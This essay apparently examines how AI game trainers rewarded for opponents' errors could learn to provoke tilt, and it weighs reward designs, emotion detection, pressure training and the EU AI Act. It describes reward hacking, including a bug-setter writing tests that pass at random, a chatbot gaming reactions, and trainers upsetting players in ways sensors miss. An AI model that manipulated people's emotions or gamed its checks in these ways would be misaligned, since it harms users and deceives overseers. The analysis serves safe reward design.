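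Zhang and colleagues also built a different measure. It predicts each answer from the pupil's past successes and failures, then uses 17 features, such as the time taken, to explain the difference between the predicted and actual answers. By this measure, careless pupils were more often confused or frustrated (r = 0.27). The two measures also gave conflicting estimates for individual errors (r = −0.21). The new one put the probability of carelessness close to 47% for almost every error, so it is of little use for judging a single mistake.

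Nobody can say which measure is right, because there is no independent record of which errors were careless. Zhang and colleagues report that observers have been unable to identify carelessness confidently, even from replays. The contextual slip model also works poorly on questions that need several skills. This is a serious limitation in chess, where one move can depend on calculation, knowledge of endings and judgement of the opponent's threats.

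### Signs of emotion during play

Response time is the easiest sign to collect, since game servers record it. But people think longer in complex positions, as *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) found in 70,150 moves from Lichess games, using a measure of how many plausible moves each position offers. An evaluator therefore has to compare each response time with the time such a position normally takes. Dziwniel and Lu's model predicts that time with an average error of 2.3 seconds, which is large given that people with plenty of time left average only 4.5 seconds per move. One fast move is therefore weak evidence of tilt. Slow moves are also ambiguous, because amateurs blundered more often after thinking for longer, even in the same position.

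Sensors and cameras might add evidence where the law permits them. In *The Frustrometer*, Ellemose, Wanner and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 students' eye movements, mouse movements, heart rate and skin response as they answered questions about interactive charts. An observer marked when each student seemed stuck, which the researchers treat as a precursor of frustration. The best programs trained on this data could tell stuck students from on-track ones about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers tested the programs on students left out of the training data, but only ten students remained in the final analysis. Mouse and eye movements were the most useful signals.

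In ordinary use the results would be worse, because students were stuck only 13% of the time. One of the best programs detected 93% of the stuck periods, but its overall accuracy implies that it also raised an alarm in about half of the others, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. The labels are also uncertain, since a second observer who checked part of one student's session agreed with the first 66% of the time. Even detecting that a student is stuck does not show whether an error comes from missing skill or lost composure, because a calm student who lacks a skill gets stuck too.

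In *When Anger Strikes*, Zdravkovic Barber, Engels and Woodruff (2026) filmed 32 children playing four short games, two of them about mathematics, and used a program to read emotions from their faces. Children who looked angrier scored lower (p = 0.008), while heart rate and the feelings they had reported beforehand did not predict their scores. The program was trained mostly on posed or prompted expressions, and its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.65 out of 1. The researchers did not adjust for mathematical ability, so children who were weaker at mathematics may have scored lower and become angry as a result.

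*Enhancing emotion recognition in virtual reality* cites a higher figure from another setting, an experiment that used skin response to tell emotions apart with up to 89% accuracy. But recognising emotions in virtual scenes is a different task from deciding whether anger caused a bad move. Bodily signals can also have causes other than emotion. *Emotion- and Performance-in-the-Loop*, which describes an exercise game, ignores arousal because it mostly reflects physical effort. Faces may show little emotion. In *Mobile Game Evaluation Method Based on Data Mining of Affective Time Series*, software rated players as mostly neutral.

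Researchers can also ask players how they feel, or have trained observers judge it. *The Confrustion Constellation* explains that many automatic detectors are trained on such observers' labels, typically matched to 20-second clips of activity. These detectors therefore reproduce any mistakes the observers make. *Conceptualization and validation of the TILT questionnaire* reports that tilt builds up gradually and can end in an outburst or in a loss of energy and motivation. A detector trained to find angry faces would probably miss the second outcome, which resembles demoralisation.

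### How an opponent could distort the evidence

An error-seeking opponent influences the play that the evaluator uses to judge it. The distortions in this table could follow from the way the opponent plays, even if it does not intend to deceive.

| Method | What it needs | What it misses | How the opponent could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Many graded decisions and a settled baseline | Brief tilt and the cause of any single error | Upset the player while the evaluator is collecting the baseline |
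| Retesting | Equivalent problems and a settled player | What the player knew before learning from the error | Upset the player again at the retest |
| Contextual slip model | Later answers on the same skill | Upsets that last for several questions | Keep the player upset from one question to the next |
| Signs of emotion | Timing, sensors or honest answers | Emotion that does not show | Discourage the player without causing visible anger |

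The opponent could also make missing skill look like tilt. A pupil will make more errors against a good diagnostic trainer than their rating predicts, so an evaluator who relied on ratings might accuse the trainer of provocation when it was only exposing gaps in the pupil's skill. A baseline from the pupil's games against other opponents would help if those games included enough positions of the same kind. The evaluator should also run the retests without the trainer.

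Researchers can check these methods on a simulated player, because its state is known. In *Ailed*, the engine's mood is a number that a researcher can reset. After an error under stress, the researcher could return to the same position, set the mood to neutral and have the engine choose a move a thousand times. The frequency of the same error would give its chance in a settled state, which the researcher could compare with each method's estimate. Success would show only that a method can detect the kind of tilt programmed into *Ailed*.

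## Trainer rewards that do not pay for emotionally induced errors

An error-seeking opponent has already earned its reward for every emotionally induced error by the time a coach identifies it. To remove the incentive to provoke, a designer has to change what the opponent earns reward for.

A simple way to check a proposed reward is to apply it to the invented example with 40 decisions. In that example, a settled player chooses correctly 90% of the time and a player on tilt 82% of the time, in positions of the same difficulty. If the reward is higher when the player is on tilt, it gives the trainer an incentive to cause tilt.

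### Two scores for choosing useful challenges

Researchers who train programs on computer-generated tasks face a related problem, because a task-setter rewarded for the learner's failure may set tasks that teach nothing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues studied this with mazes in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). One program, the adversary, placed the walls, the start and the goal, and another, the protagonist, tried to reach the goal. An adversary rewarded whenever the protagonist did badly had an incentive to make the goal unreachable.

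The researchers therefore added a third program, the antagonist, which attempts the same maze. The adversary's reward is then the protagonist's regret, the gap between what is achievable and what the protagonist achieves:

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

An impossible maze now earns the adversary no reward, because both programs fail. Protagonists trained with this method, called PAIRED, reached the goal of an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40% of attempts. Those trained against the failure-seeking adversary reached it in 10%, and those trained on random mazes never did.

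Regret is a poor reward when the opponent can change the pupil's emotional state as well as the task. Suppose the comparison player is exactly as skilled as the pupil and always stays settled. Regret is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 while the pupil is settled and 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08 once the pupil is on tilt, so the opponent could earn reward only by provoking the pupil. With a stronger comparison player, the opponent would also earn reward for the pupil's lack of skill, but tilt would still add 0.08.

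To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best run with the protagonist's average. Given several tries at a chess position, a settled comparison player would almost always get it right at least once. Regret would then be about equal to each pupil's error rate, 0.10 for the settled pupil and 0.18 for the one on tilt.

A trainer rewarded for regret would gain nothing from tilt if the comparison player were equally upset. But in PAIRED the comparison player is the antagonist, which earns reward for outscoring the protagonist, so it would benefit from learning to stay calm. A program without moods would be unaffected anyway.

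Some systems also use regret to choose opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which keeps a group of opponents and looks for the combination of opponent and level that produces the most regret. In a small worked example, choosing the two together gives a regret of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for choosing them separately. With human students, the same search might pick an opponent that stalls and the kind of game in which stalling does the most harm.

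Exact regret requires knowing the best possible play, so most methods estimate it. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that the usual estimates favoured levels that a program could already solve. They proposed scoring each level by its learnability instead:

learnability = p × (1 − p),

where p is the program's chance of success. The first factor is the chance that the program will have a success to learn from, and the second is how much room it has to improve. The score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for a level that the program always or never solves. Training on the levels with the highest scores produced more robust programs in all four of the settings they tried.

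For the settled player in the example, learnability is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. When the player is on tilt, it rises to 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148, an increase of nearly two-thirds. Rutherford and colleagues point out that the same formula measures how inconsistent the program's performance is. Tilt makes the player less consistent without giving them more to learn from the position.

If tilt lowers a player's success rate by 8 percentage points, it raises learnability only in positions that the player gets right more than 54% of the time when calm. In harder positions, an opponent rewarded for learnability would get more reward by keeping the player calm.

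Both scores judge a task by the learner's results. This makes sense if the task-setter can affect those results only through the task, as was true in these experiments, where the learners were programs with no mood to influence. Both scores are still used to train programs. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tries to improve estimates of regret, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability to choose levels.

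### How a task-setter can earn reward for useless failures

Developers of language models also train one model, or one copy of a model, to set tasks for another. A common reward in this kind of training is highest when the solver succeeds half the time:

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|.

This reward also rises when tilt lowers the solver's success rate, from 0.20 at 90% to 0.36 at 82%. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that the reward often leads the task-setter to invent badly posed or unsolvable tasks, and adds a filter that rejects them. Such a filter would not stop provocation, because an upset player can misplay a sound position. The reward also does not reliably help the solver. In an experiment in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), it lowered final accuracy by 2%.

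The closest parallel to tilt is in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), in which a language model plants bugs in working software and then learns to repair them. The expected reward for planting a bug is highest when the model repairs it only occasionally, at a success rate of about 20% if it gets eight attempts per bug.

The paper shows that a bug-setter could reach this target without setting a real problem, by writing a test that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the solver does. If the rules forbade randomness, it could make the result depend on a scrambled version of the solver's code, which would be just as unpredictable. Either way, the bug-setter would earn its full reward without teaching the solver anything.

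A provoking opponent similarly lowers the player's success rate without testing their skill. The paper's argument is theoretical, though, and its experiment offers little evidence that the incentive was strong in practice. Rewarding the bug-setter according to the solver's success rate produced almost the same final results as rewarding it for any valid bug. The researchers suspect that the bug-setter learned little from a single noisy number about what makes a bug hard.

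### Paying for a settled player's errors

A more direct solution is settled-state scoring. After each decision, the opponent's reward is the predicted chance that this player would have made an error there if they were settled, whether or not they actually made one.

In the 40-decision example, the opponent spends five easy moves provoking the player, who then faces 35 ordinary decisions on tilt. Under settled-state scoring, the opponent receives 5 × 0.05 + 35 × 0.10 = 3.75, compared with 4.0 for ordinary play. The table shows the total for each reward.

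| What the opponent earns | Ordinary play | Provocation |
|---|---|---|
| Observed errors | 4.00 | 6.55 |
| Regret, compared with an equally skilled settled player | 0.00 | 2.80 |
| Learnability | 3.60 | 5.40 |
| Highest reward at a 50% success rate | 8.00 | 13.10 |
| Settled-state errors | 4.00 | 3.75 |

Provocation lowers the opponent's reward only under settled-state scoring, and only because it used up five moves. A taunt that used no moves would earn the same 4.0 as silence, so the opponent would have no reason to send or avoid it.

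The calculation also assumes that the player's mood does not change which positions arise. If tilt led to harder positions, with a settled error chance of 0.11 instead of 0.10, provocation would earn 0.25 + 35 × 0.11 = 4.10, slightly more than ordinary play.

### Holding the player's mood fixed in a simulation

Path-specific objectives could close this gap. Farquhar and colleagues developed them to stop programs from manipulating delicate things such as a person's beliefs. The designer scores each action in a simulation where the delicate part develops as if the program had not influenced it. For a chess trainer, the simulated pupil would stay calm however often the trainer stalled, so the trainer could not earn reward from the bad positions that follow tilt.

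The designer has to decide what the pupil's mood would otherwise have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest holding the delicate part at a fixed value, assuming it changes in some typical way, or simulating how it would change under a trustworthy default program. A chess trainer's designer could assume that the pupil stays calm, tires at the usual rate, or feels as they would against an ordinary opponent, including the normal disappointment of losing.

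A toy example in the paper shows how this changes behaviour. A program has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while one scored as if the person were still standing there takes the long way.

However, if the person falls in by accident, the second program takes the short path. A chess trainer built this way, with the pupil's mood held at its current value, would not make a pupil angry, but it might steer one who arrived angry into positions that angry people misplay. Holding the simulated mood at "settled", whatever the pupil's real mood, would remove this incentive as well.

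Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated news recommender that earned reward for clicks, treating users' tastes as the delicate part. All three ways of estimating how tastes would otherwise develop slowed the drift without meaningfully reducing the recommender's accuracy. But tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

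The method removes the incentive to upset a pupil, but the trainer can still do so as a side effect. A trainer that sets hard positions only to find gaps in a pupil's knowledge may still frustrate the pupil. In the letter-counting contest, people lost confidence when they competed against a faster robot, even though it had no incentive to upset them.

Another difficulty is that mood and position keep affecting each other, so experiments alone cannot measure the effect of an action over several moves with mood held fixed. The designer also needs a simulation and assumptions about how the two interact. Psychological states are also hard to observe, according to the paper, and its tests used simulations, not people.

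### The cost of relying on a prediction

Settled-state scoring depends on the accuracy of its prediction model. Suppose the model predicts that a pupil will err in 10% of rook endings, but the pupil never studied them and errs in 40%. A trainer rewarded for predicted errors has no special reason to choose rook endings, and its reward does not change when the pupil loses several in a row. The trainer will mostly test weaknesses that the model already predicts.

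The trainer may also find unusual positions where the model wrongly predicts many errors, and keep returning to them. This is a realistic concern, because the adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on one model of human choices lost most of their effect on another.

Updating the model with new games would help, but any games the pupil played on tilt would raise the baseline. If a quarter of the decisions came from tilted play, the predicted error rate would rise from 10% to 12%. The trainer would then earn 4.8 instead of 4.0 for every 40 ordinary decisions, which gives it a reason to upset pupils in the games used for updating. The baseline should therefore be built from the pupil's games against other opponents.

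A designer could compromise by counting real errors but reducing the reward for each one when the player seems upset. The weight would be

predicted error chance when settled / predicted error chance in the current state.

For the player on tilt, the weight is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56, so the expected reward per decision is 0.18 × 0.56 = 0.10, the same as for a calm player. If the pupil is calm, the weight is 1, and the trainer earns the full 0.40 per decision for discovering the weakness in rook endings. But the weight is also 1 whenever the model fails to detect tilt, so the more the reward depends on real errors, the more the trainer gains from undetected tilt.

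Rewarding the trainer only for errors that the pupil repeats later, when calm, can still reward provocation, although it seems to avoid the need for a model. Suppose a calm pupil has a 10% chance of error in every position. The chance of an error both in the game and at the retest is then 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 per decision. If the pupil is on tilt during the game and the chance of error there rises to 18%, the combined chance is 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.018, because more errors lead to more retests. The evaluator should instead retest a random sample of all the positions, including those the pupil got right, and base the reward only on the retest. This takes more of the pupil's time.

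### Taking away the means of provocation

A designer could also leave the reward unchanged and limit what the opponent can do. Without a chat window, the opponent cannot send taunts. If the server releases each of its moves after a standard delay, it cannot stall within a move or rush the player with instant replies. These limits are easy to add, and they work even if nobody can predict or measure the player's mood.

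But moves alone can frustrate people. The opponent could shuffle its pieces to prolong a game it has already won, or repeatedly let the player come close to winning. Suppose that without chat or control of the pace, the opponent can raise the error rate on the last 35 decisions to only 12%, rather than 18%. Provocation would then produce 0.25 + 35 × 0.12 = 4.45 errors, still more than the 4.0 from ordinary play.

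Dezfouli and colleagues' go/no-go adversary was tightly restricted but still led people to make more errors, though not necessarily through emotion. Restrictions can also remove useful practice. For example, a pupil who panics when an opponent replies instantly might benefit from practising against one that does.

### Penalising signs of frustration

If the designer has a way to measure frustration, the reward could be

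errors − penalty × signs of frustration.

Suppose a camera flags visible anger in 60% of the decisions a player makes on tilt, never flags a settled player, and each flag subtracts 0.15 errors from the opponent's total. The provocation in the example would produce 21 flags, and the opponent's total would fall from 6.55 to 3.40, less than the 4.0 from ordinary play. But if the opponent discouraged players quietly enough that the camera flagged only 20% of the affected decisions, it would earn 5.50, so training would favour provocation that the camera misses.

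Language models have already produced a mild version of this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions from its users. People often give this reaction at the end of a conversation, and the most strongly trained version used "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye every turn. The researchers suggest requiring the chatbot to stay helpful while it earns love reactions, instead of adding the two scores.

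Sensors can also mistake concentration for frustration. A pupil concentrating on an instructive position may frown or stop moving the mouse, so a trainer that loses reward for these signs might avoid the problems that would teach the pupil most.

Researchers have tried rewards based on measured emotion with children, although not to restrain an error-seeking opponent. In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016) built a robot that earned reward when software judged from a child's face that the child was engaged and in a pleasant mood. The children learned new words. Those whose robot adapted to them also showed a significant rise in valence (how pleasant their feelings appeared) compared with children whose robot did not adapt.

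Leite, Pereira and colleagues (2012) report a preliminary study of another robot, which kept children company as they played chess and adapted its supportive responses to each child. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the robot's reward was the change in the child's valence after it offered support.

These studies show that a program can learn from people's measured emotions during real lessons. But the robots were meant to improve the children's mood. An opponent that got more reward by upsetting players would have a much stronger incentive to find ways of upsetting them that the sensor missed.

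### Paying for what the pupil learns

A trainer could instead earn reward when the pupil makes fewer errors on a later test. If the pupil is calm for that test, mistakes made on tilt during training do not by themselves earn the trainer any reward. This reward is also closer to what a coach wants, but it suits stress-testing less well, because a tester wants to find a weakness even if the player cannot correct it.

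When the solver is a program, a researcher can measure its improvement on a copy. The SOAR method trains a copy of the solver on a group of new problems, tests it, and rewards the task-setter for the gain. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports that a reconstruction of SOAR needed 16 training runs for each step. Every problem in a group received the same reward, so the 256 problems in each step received only two to four different reward values. The task-setter therefore learned little about which problems had helped.

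A trainer's effect on a human pupil is hard to measure because the pupil can't be copied and people improve slowly. Suppose good training lowers a pupil's error rate from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 3,200 decisions before training and 3,200 after, or 160 games in total at 40 decisions per game. Even then, the result would not show which of the trainer's moves had helped.

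A quicker estimate of improvement can create new loopholes. CompassPlay avoids SOAR's extra training runs by checking whether learning from a new problem would change the solver in the same direction as learning from reference problems. In one experiment, the task-setter had to invent theorems, and each reference problem was a theorem it had just seen. By the 75th round of training, 96% of the theorems that qualified for this reward were near-copies of the ones it had seen. Lowering the reward for similar theorems reduced the copying. A chess trainer might likewise repeat positions that resemble the test, which would raise the pupil's score without improving their play much.

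A trainer rewarded for improvement can also earn reward from tilt if it influences the first test. It could upset the pupil beforehand, let them calm down, and earn reward when their error rate falls back from 18% to 10%. To prevent this, the evaluator should give the first test before the pupil meets the trainer.

Even with a fair first test, the trainer would have a reason to influence the pupil's mood. Some people in Yip and colleagues' experiments worked harder after trash talk, so a trainer might learn to insult pupils who practise more when they are angry. The reward would then favour provocation that helps learning, but a designer might still want to forbid such provocation.

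Rewards that include learning have also been used with children. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020), a review, describes a robot designed to teach language rather than to seek errors, whose reward combined a child's engagement with how much the child had learned.

### A test before and after play

An experiment can check whether the trainer leaves people playing worse, whatever reward the builder chooses. The builder prepares two sets of 40 positions, matched for difficulty and unrelated to anything the trainer is likely to teach. Each player solves one set before playing and the other immediately afterwards, with the same time limit. Half the players get the sets in the opposite order. The server presents the positions, so the trainer cannot influence them or earn reward from the answers.

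The builder assigns players at random to the trainer or to a control opponent. The effect of the trainer is

(errors after − errors before, with the trainer) − (errors after − errors before, with the control).

Suppose both groups begin with an error rate of 10%. After play, it is 15% in the trainer's group and 11% in the control group, perhaps because everyone is a little tired. The trainer's effect is 4 percentage points. If luck were the only source of variation, the builder would need about 50 players in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. In practice, the builder would need more, because people react differently.

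The control opponent should set positions that are as hard for a calm player as the trainer's, in games of about the same length. If it played casual chess, the trainer's group might do worse afterwards because the harder positions had tired them. The builder should also pay everyone to complete the second test, including those who quit the game, because otherwise the most upset players may be missing from the results.

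Some tilt may fade before the second test begins, so the server could also interrupt games in both groups at random moments with a neutral position. Even if the average effect is zero, a trainer might be upsetting some players while others concentrate harder. The builder could look for people who did especially badly after play, but some of them would just have been unlucky.

Rutherford and colleagues face a similar problem in finding the levels on which a program does worst. They try each level ten times, then rerun the program on the worst ones and report only the new results. The repeat matters because a level with a 10% chance of failure will produce three or more failures in ten tries about 7% of the time. A builder who suspects the trainer upsets certain people should likewise invite them back for another session before drawing a conclusion.

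If the trainer does cause extra errors, the builder still has to find out whether the reward is responsible. A harmless-looking habit, such as always choosing long endings, might upset people for reasons unrelated to the reward. To test this, a third group could face a trainer built the same way but with settled-state scoring. If rewarding observed errors taught the first trainer to provoke people, the third group should make fewer extra errors afterwards than the first trainer's players.

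## Whether composure is a skill the opponent should test

A trainer that earns no reward for errors caused by emotion ignores composure, which matters in competition. A poker player who knows the right play but cannot make it after a bad beat still loses money, and a real opponent will not wait for them to calm down. On this view, a designer who stops the trainer from putting players on tilt hides a real weakness from the player and the coach.

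### Composure as part of poker skill

In *Poker as a Domain of Expertise* (2020), Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues divide poker skill into technical skill and emotion regulation. Technical skill includes judging the strength of a hand, betting unpredictably, reading opponents and keeping enough money in reserve. Emotion regulation is the ability to get through losing streaks without making worse decisions. They argue that nobody can play consistently well without both.

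Their reason is that good poker decisions often lead to bad results. They simulated 900 players of equal skill, each with an expected win of €3 per 100 hands. After 200,000 hands, a player should be about €6,000 ahead, but the luckiest had won more than €15,000 and the unluckiest had lost about €5,000. A real player with the same bad luck would have to keep playing well through long stretches of undeserved losses.

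Good moves lead to good results more reliably in chess than in poker. Palomäki and colleagues suggest that composure may separate the very best chess players from those just below them, but that grandmasters almost never lose to beginners because they lost their composure. They think tilt can make an expert poker player play like an amateur. They offer this comparison as a conceptual model and have not measured it. If they are right, a chess coach has less to gain from testing composure than a poker coach does.

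The objection also applies to the term "skill-revealing error", which covers only errors the player would have made when settled. If composure is a skill, an error made on tilt also reveals a missing skill. The settled-state test can separate the two kinds of error, but it does not establish which kind a coach should care about. A coach preparing a player for a tournament full of hostile opponents has good reason to care about both.

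It is less clear that a player can learn composure from being upset. Palomäki and colleagues know of no established routine for practising it in poker, and point out that losing a significant amount of money is hard to simulate in training. Experienced players report being calmer, but this may be because people who cannot bear losing give up the game. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same players for years, and the review found no study that had done so. Even if composure could not be trained, a player who knew their weakness could set a limit on losses or stop after a bad beat.

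### What practice under pressure achieves

Athletes and police officers already train for composure. In pressure training, people practise a skill while something such as a prize, a punishment or a watching coach makes it more important to do well. Low, Sandercock and colleagues, in *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, combined 14 studies, ten in sport and four in law enforcement, with 394 participants in total. Each study compared people who had trained under pressure with a control group, then tested both groups under pressure.

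They measured the benefit with Hedges' g, which is roughly

(average score after pressure training − average score of the control group) / standard deviation of scores,

with a correction for small samples. Across all 14 studies g was 0.85, but one study of police trainees had an unusually large effect. Without it, g fell to 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.94. (The paper's abstract gives the interval as 0.43 to 1.12, which does not match the analysis.) If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.67 means that the average person trained under pressure would outperform about 75% of the control group. In one of the golf experiments, the pressure-trained group holed over 2.5 more putts out of 25.

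The control groups had practised as much as the others, so extra practice does not explain the difference. Pressure training seemed to help people perform while anxious rather than make them calm. In a study of dart players by Oudejans and Pijpers, both groups were still anxious in the final test, but those who had practised under pressure kept up their performance. Players who had been exposed to pressure without practising their throws at the same time got worse. This supports the objection, because a chess pupil who is provoked during a game also has to keep choosing moves.

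The studies were small, with an average of 28 participants, and Low and colleagues expected unclear or high risks of bias in most of them, since psychologists seldom conceal who will be in which group. Only one study tested people again weeks or months later. None tested whether practising one skill under pressure helps with another, and people generally faced the same kind of pressure in the test as in training. Three studies with more than five sessions had a smaller average effect (0.42), but their results varied so much that the true effect could be large or negative.

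The pressures used in these studies also differ from the causes of tilt. Eight studies had someone judge the participants, six offered rewards and four used forfeits, such as cleaning a changing room. These pressures make people anxious about what might happen next, while a poker player on tilt is usually angry about something that has already happened. Police officers who learn to shoot accurately while an opponent fires soap bullets at them may not have learned to stay calm after an insult or an unlucky card. None of the 14 studies involved poker or chess.

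### Two weaknesses in one score

Even if provocation can train composure, rewarding an opponent for the total number of errors is a poor way to do it. Suppose two pupils each play a game with 40 equally hard decisions, and the opponent upsets them halfway through. Anna gets 17.5% of her decisions wrong whatever her mood. Ben gets 10% wrong when settled and 25% wrong when upset. Each makes seven errors on average, so the opponent expects the same reward from both, even though only Ben plays worse when upset.

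| Pupil | Expected errors in 20 settled decisions | Expected errors in 20 upset decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The pupils have the same total but need different help. Anna should study the positions she gets wrong, while Ben should work on how he plays after he gets upset. The opponent's tactics affect which weakness shows up most in the record. If the opponent had provoked them from the first move, Ben would have made ten errors to Anna's seven, and a coach might have sent him for the extra lessons that Anna needs.

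A coach could instead report two numbers for each pupil:

- the error rate when settled
- the error rate under pressure minus the error rate when settled

Anna would score 17.5% and 0 points, and Ben would score 10% and 15 points. The coach would need about 100 decisions in each condition, or five games in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Ben's at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more games.

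This only partly answers the objection. It shows that the coach should measure knowledge and composure separately, but not that composure should be left out. A designer could run ordinary sessions with settled-state scoring and separate sessions in which the coach chooses the pressure.

Gaps in knowledge and poor composure may also be hard to treat separately. Some experienced poker players told researchers that understanding variance had helped them accept bad luck, so teaching probability might improve a player's composure. In chess, a pupil who thoroughly learns a half-known ending may stop getting it wrong, whether calm or frustrated, while practice in staying calm would not teach them the ending.

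An opponent rewarded for a pupil's errors also has no reason to stop at a useful amount of pressure. If the pupil learns to ignore stalling, the opponent earns more by finding something else that upsets them. Some escalation might be good practice, but the reward does not limit it. Low and colleagues recommend balancing pressure with support, such as encouragement to learn from mistakes, but an error-seeking opponent earns nothing for giving support.

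The coach would have to set the limit on pressure, but researchers have no validated measure of it, according to *How do athletes perform well under pressure?*, a synthesis of 29 articles. The coach could start with mild pressure and watch whether the pupil recovers between sessions.

A trainer also should not avoid every problem that frustrates a pupil, but the frustration it causes should at least come from a problem worth solving. A pupil who spends ten minutes on a difficult ending may get frustrated and still learn how to draw it. Waiting ten minutes while an opponent stalls in a won position can cause the same frustration but teaches nothing about endings.

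### Whether a warning removes the pressure

Pressure training is also deliberate. *Pressure Training*, by Low, Stoker and colleagues, describes it as a strategic increase in pressure and advises coaches on who will benefit and when to use it. If a chess program happens to learn to stall during training, nobody has chosen to put the pupil under that pressure. The pupil cannot agree to the stalling in advance, because even the designer may not know about it.

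For a pupil's agreement to be meaningful, the pupil would need to know what kinds of pressure to expect and be able to stop at any time. A defender of the error-seeking opponent could reply that a pupil who knows what is coming will not be upset by it, so the test would no longer measure composure.

Many kinds of pressure still work when people know about them. A prize or a forfeit creates pressure only if people know about it, and the dart players were still anxious after training with it. The pressure in practice also doesn't have to be as strong as the real thing. In another experiment by Oudejans and Pijpers, practising with mild anxiety helped people perform when they were more anxious. In Laakasuo's poker experiment, angry players made worse decisions in one condition even though they knew that the betrayal they had read about was only a story.

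The defender's reply is more convincing for insults and unfairness. A taunt probably hurts less if the pupil knows that a coach approved it, and a player who has agreed to practise against a rigged deck has less reason to feel cheated by an unlucky card. A sense of injustice is central to many poker players' accounts of tilt, so a detailed warning might remove the emotion the coach wants to test.

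The coach could give a general warning instead. For example, a pupil might agree that three of their next twenty games will include stalling or taunts, without knowing which three. The pupil could switch this off at any time, and the coach would identify the games afterwards. The provocation would still come unexpectedly, but with the pupil's consent.

A pupil who knows about the scheme may suspect provocation in all twenty games. Even an opponent that is slow to move for an innocent reason could annoy them, so the 17 ordinary games would no longer give a clean baseline for how they play when settled. The coach should therefore measure that baseline before mentioning the scheme. To find out how much a warning matters, researchers could randomly assign pupils to no provocation, provocation with a general warning, or provocation with an exact warning, then compare their errors in the same positions.

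### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

In the European Union, consent may not be enough to make provocation lawful. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*, dates these bans from 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break it down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

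- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

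A company could not escape the ban just by showing that it never meant its trainer to upset anyone. The European Commission says the ban covers systems that manipulate people even if no human intended it, including those that learn manipulative techniques from their training data. It also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses background sounds or images to make people more anxious and distressed, influencing their behaviour to the point of significant harm.

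The third condition resembles the settled-state test, because an error caused by emotion is also a choice the person would not otherwise have made. It is unclear whether a court would treat a hurried chess move as the kind of decision the law is meant to cover.

The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most chess trainers. A pupil who gets annoyed and loses a practice game suffers little harm, and the Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly. Poker for real money can do far more harm, and Palomäki and colleagues mention extreme cases in which players on tilt lost their life savings within minutes. A program that learned to provoke such losses would be at much greater risk of breaking the law. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

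Article 5(1)(b) gives children additional protection by banning systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, when this distorts behaviour and causes significant harm. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, gives the example of toys that encourage children to take risks. It adds that the ban does not affect beneficial games and learning applications unless they meet all the criteria.

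*Chapter II*, a page on an independent website about the Act, states that consent cannot make a prohibited practice lawful. A pupil's agreement could still matter indirectly, because someone who chose to practise against taunts, knew the risks and could stop at any time may not have had their ability to make an informed decision impaired. This argument is an inference from the four conditions. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

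### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at school and work

Article 5(1)(f), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the systems are intended for medical or safety reasons. Unlike the ban on manipulation, this ban does not require proof that the system caused significant harm.

The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions and keystroke patterns, according to the law firm Freshfields. Fatigue and pain do not count as emotions. A system may infer that a pilot or driver is tired and suggest a break, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices under the EU Artificial Intelligence*. The ban covers workers but not customers.

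Where a pupil plays therefore matters as much as what the trainer measures:

| Use of a chess or games trainer | Probable position under Article 5(1)(f) |
|---|---|
| A school uses a camera to detect pupils' frustration | Banned, unless the medical or safety exception applies |
| An esports club uses a camera to detect its employees' anger | Banned, with the same exception |
| An adult uses the camera at home for fun | Outside this ban |
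| A school's program detects tiredness and suggests a break | Outside this ban, because tiredness is not an emotion |
| A school counts errors or asks pupils how they feel | Outside this ban, because neither uses biometric data |

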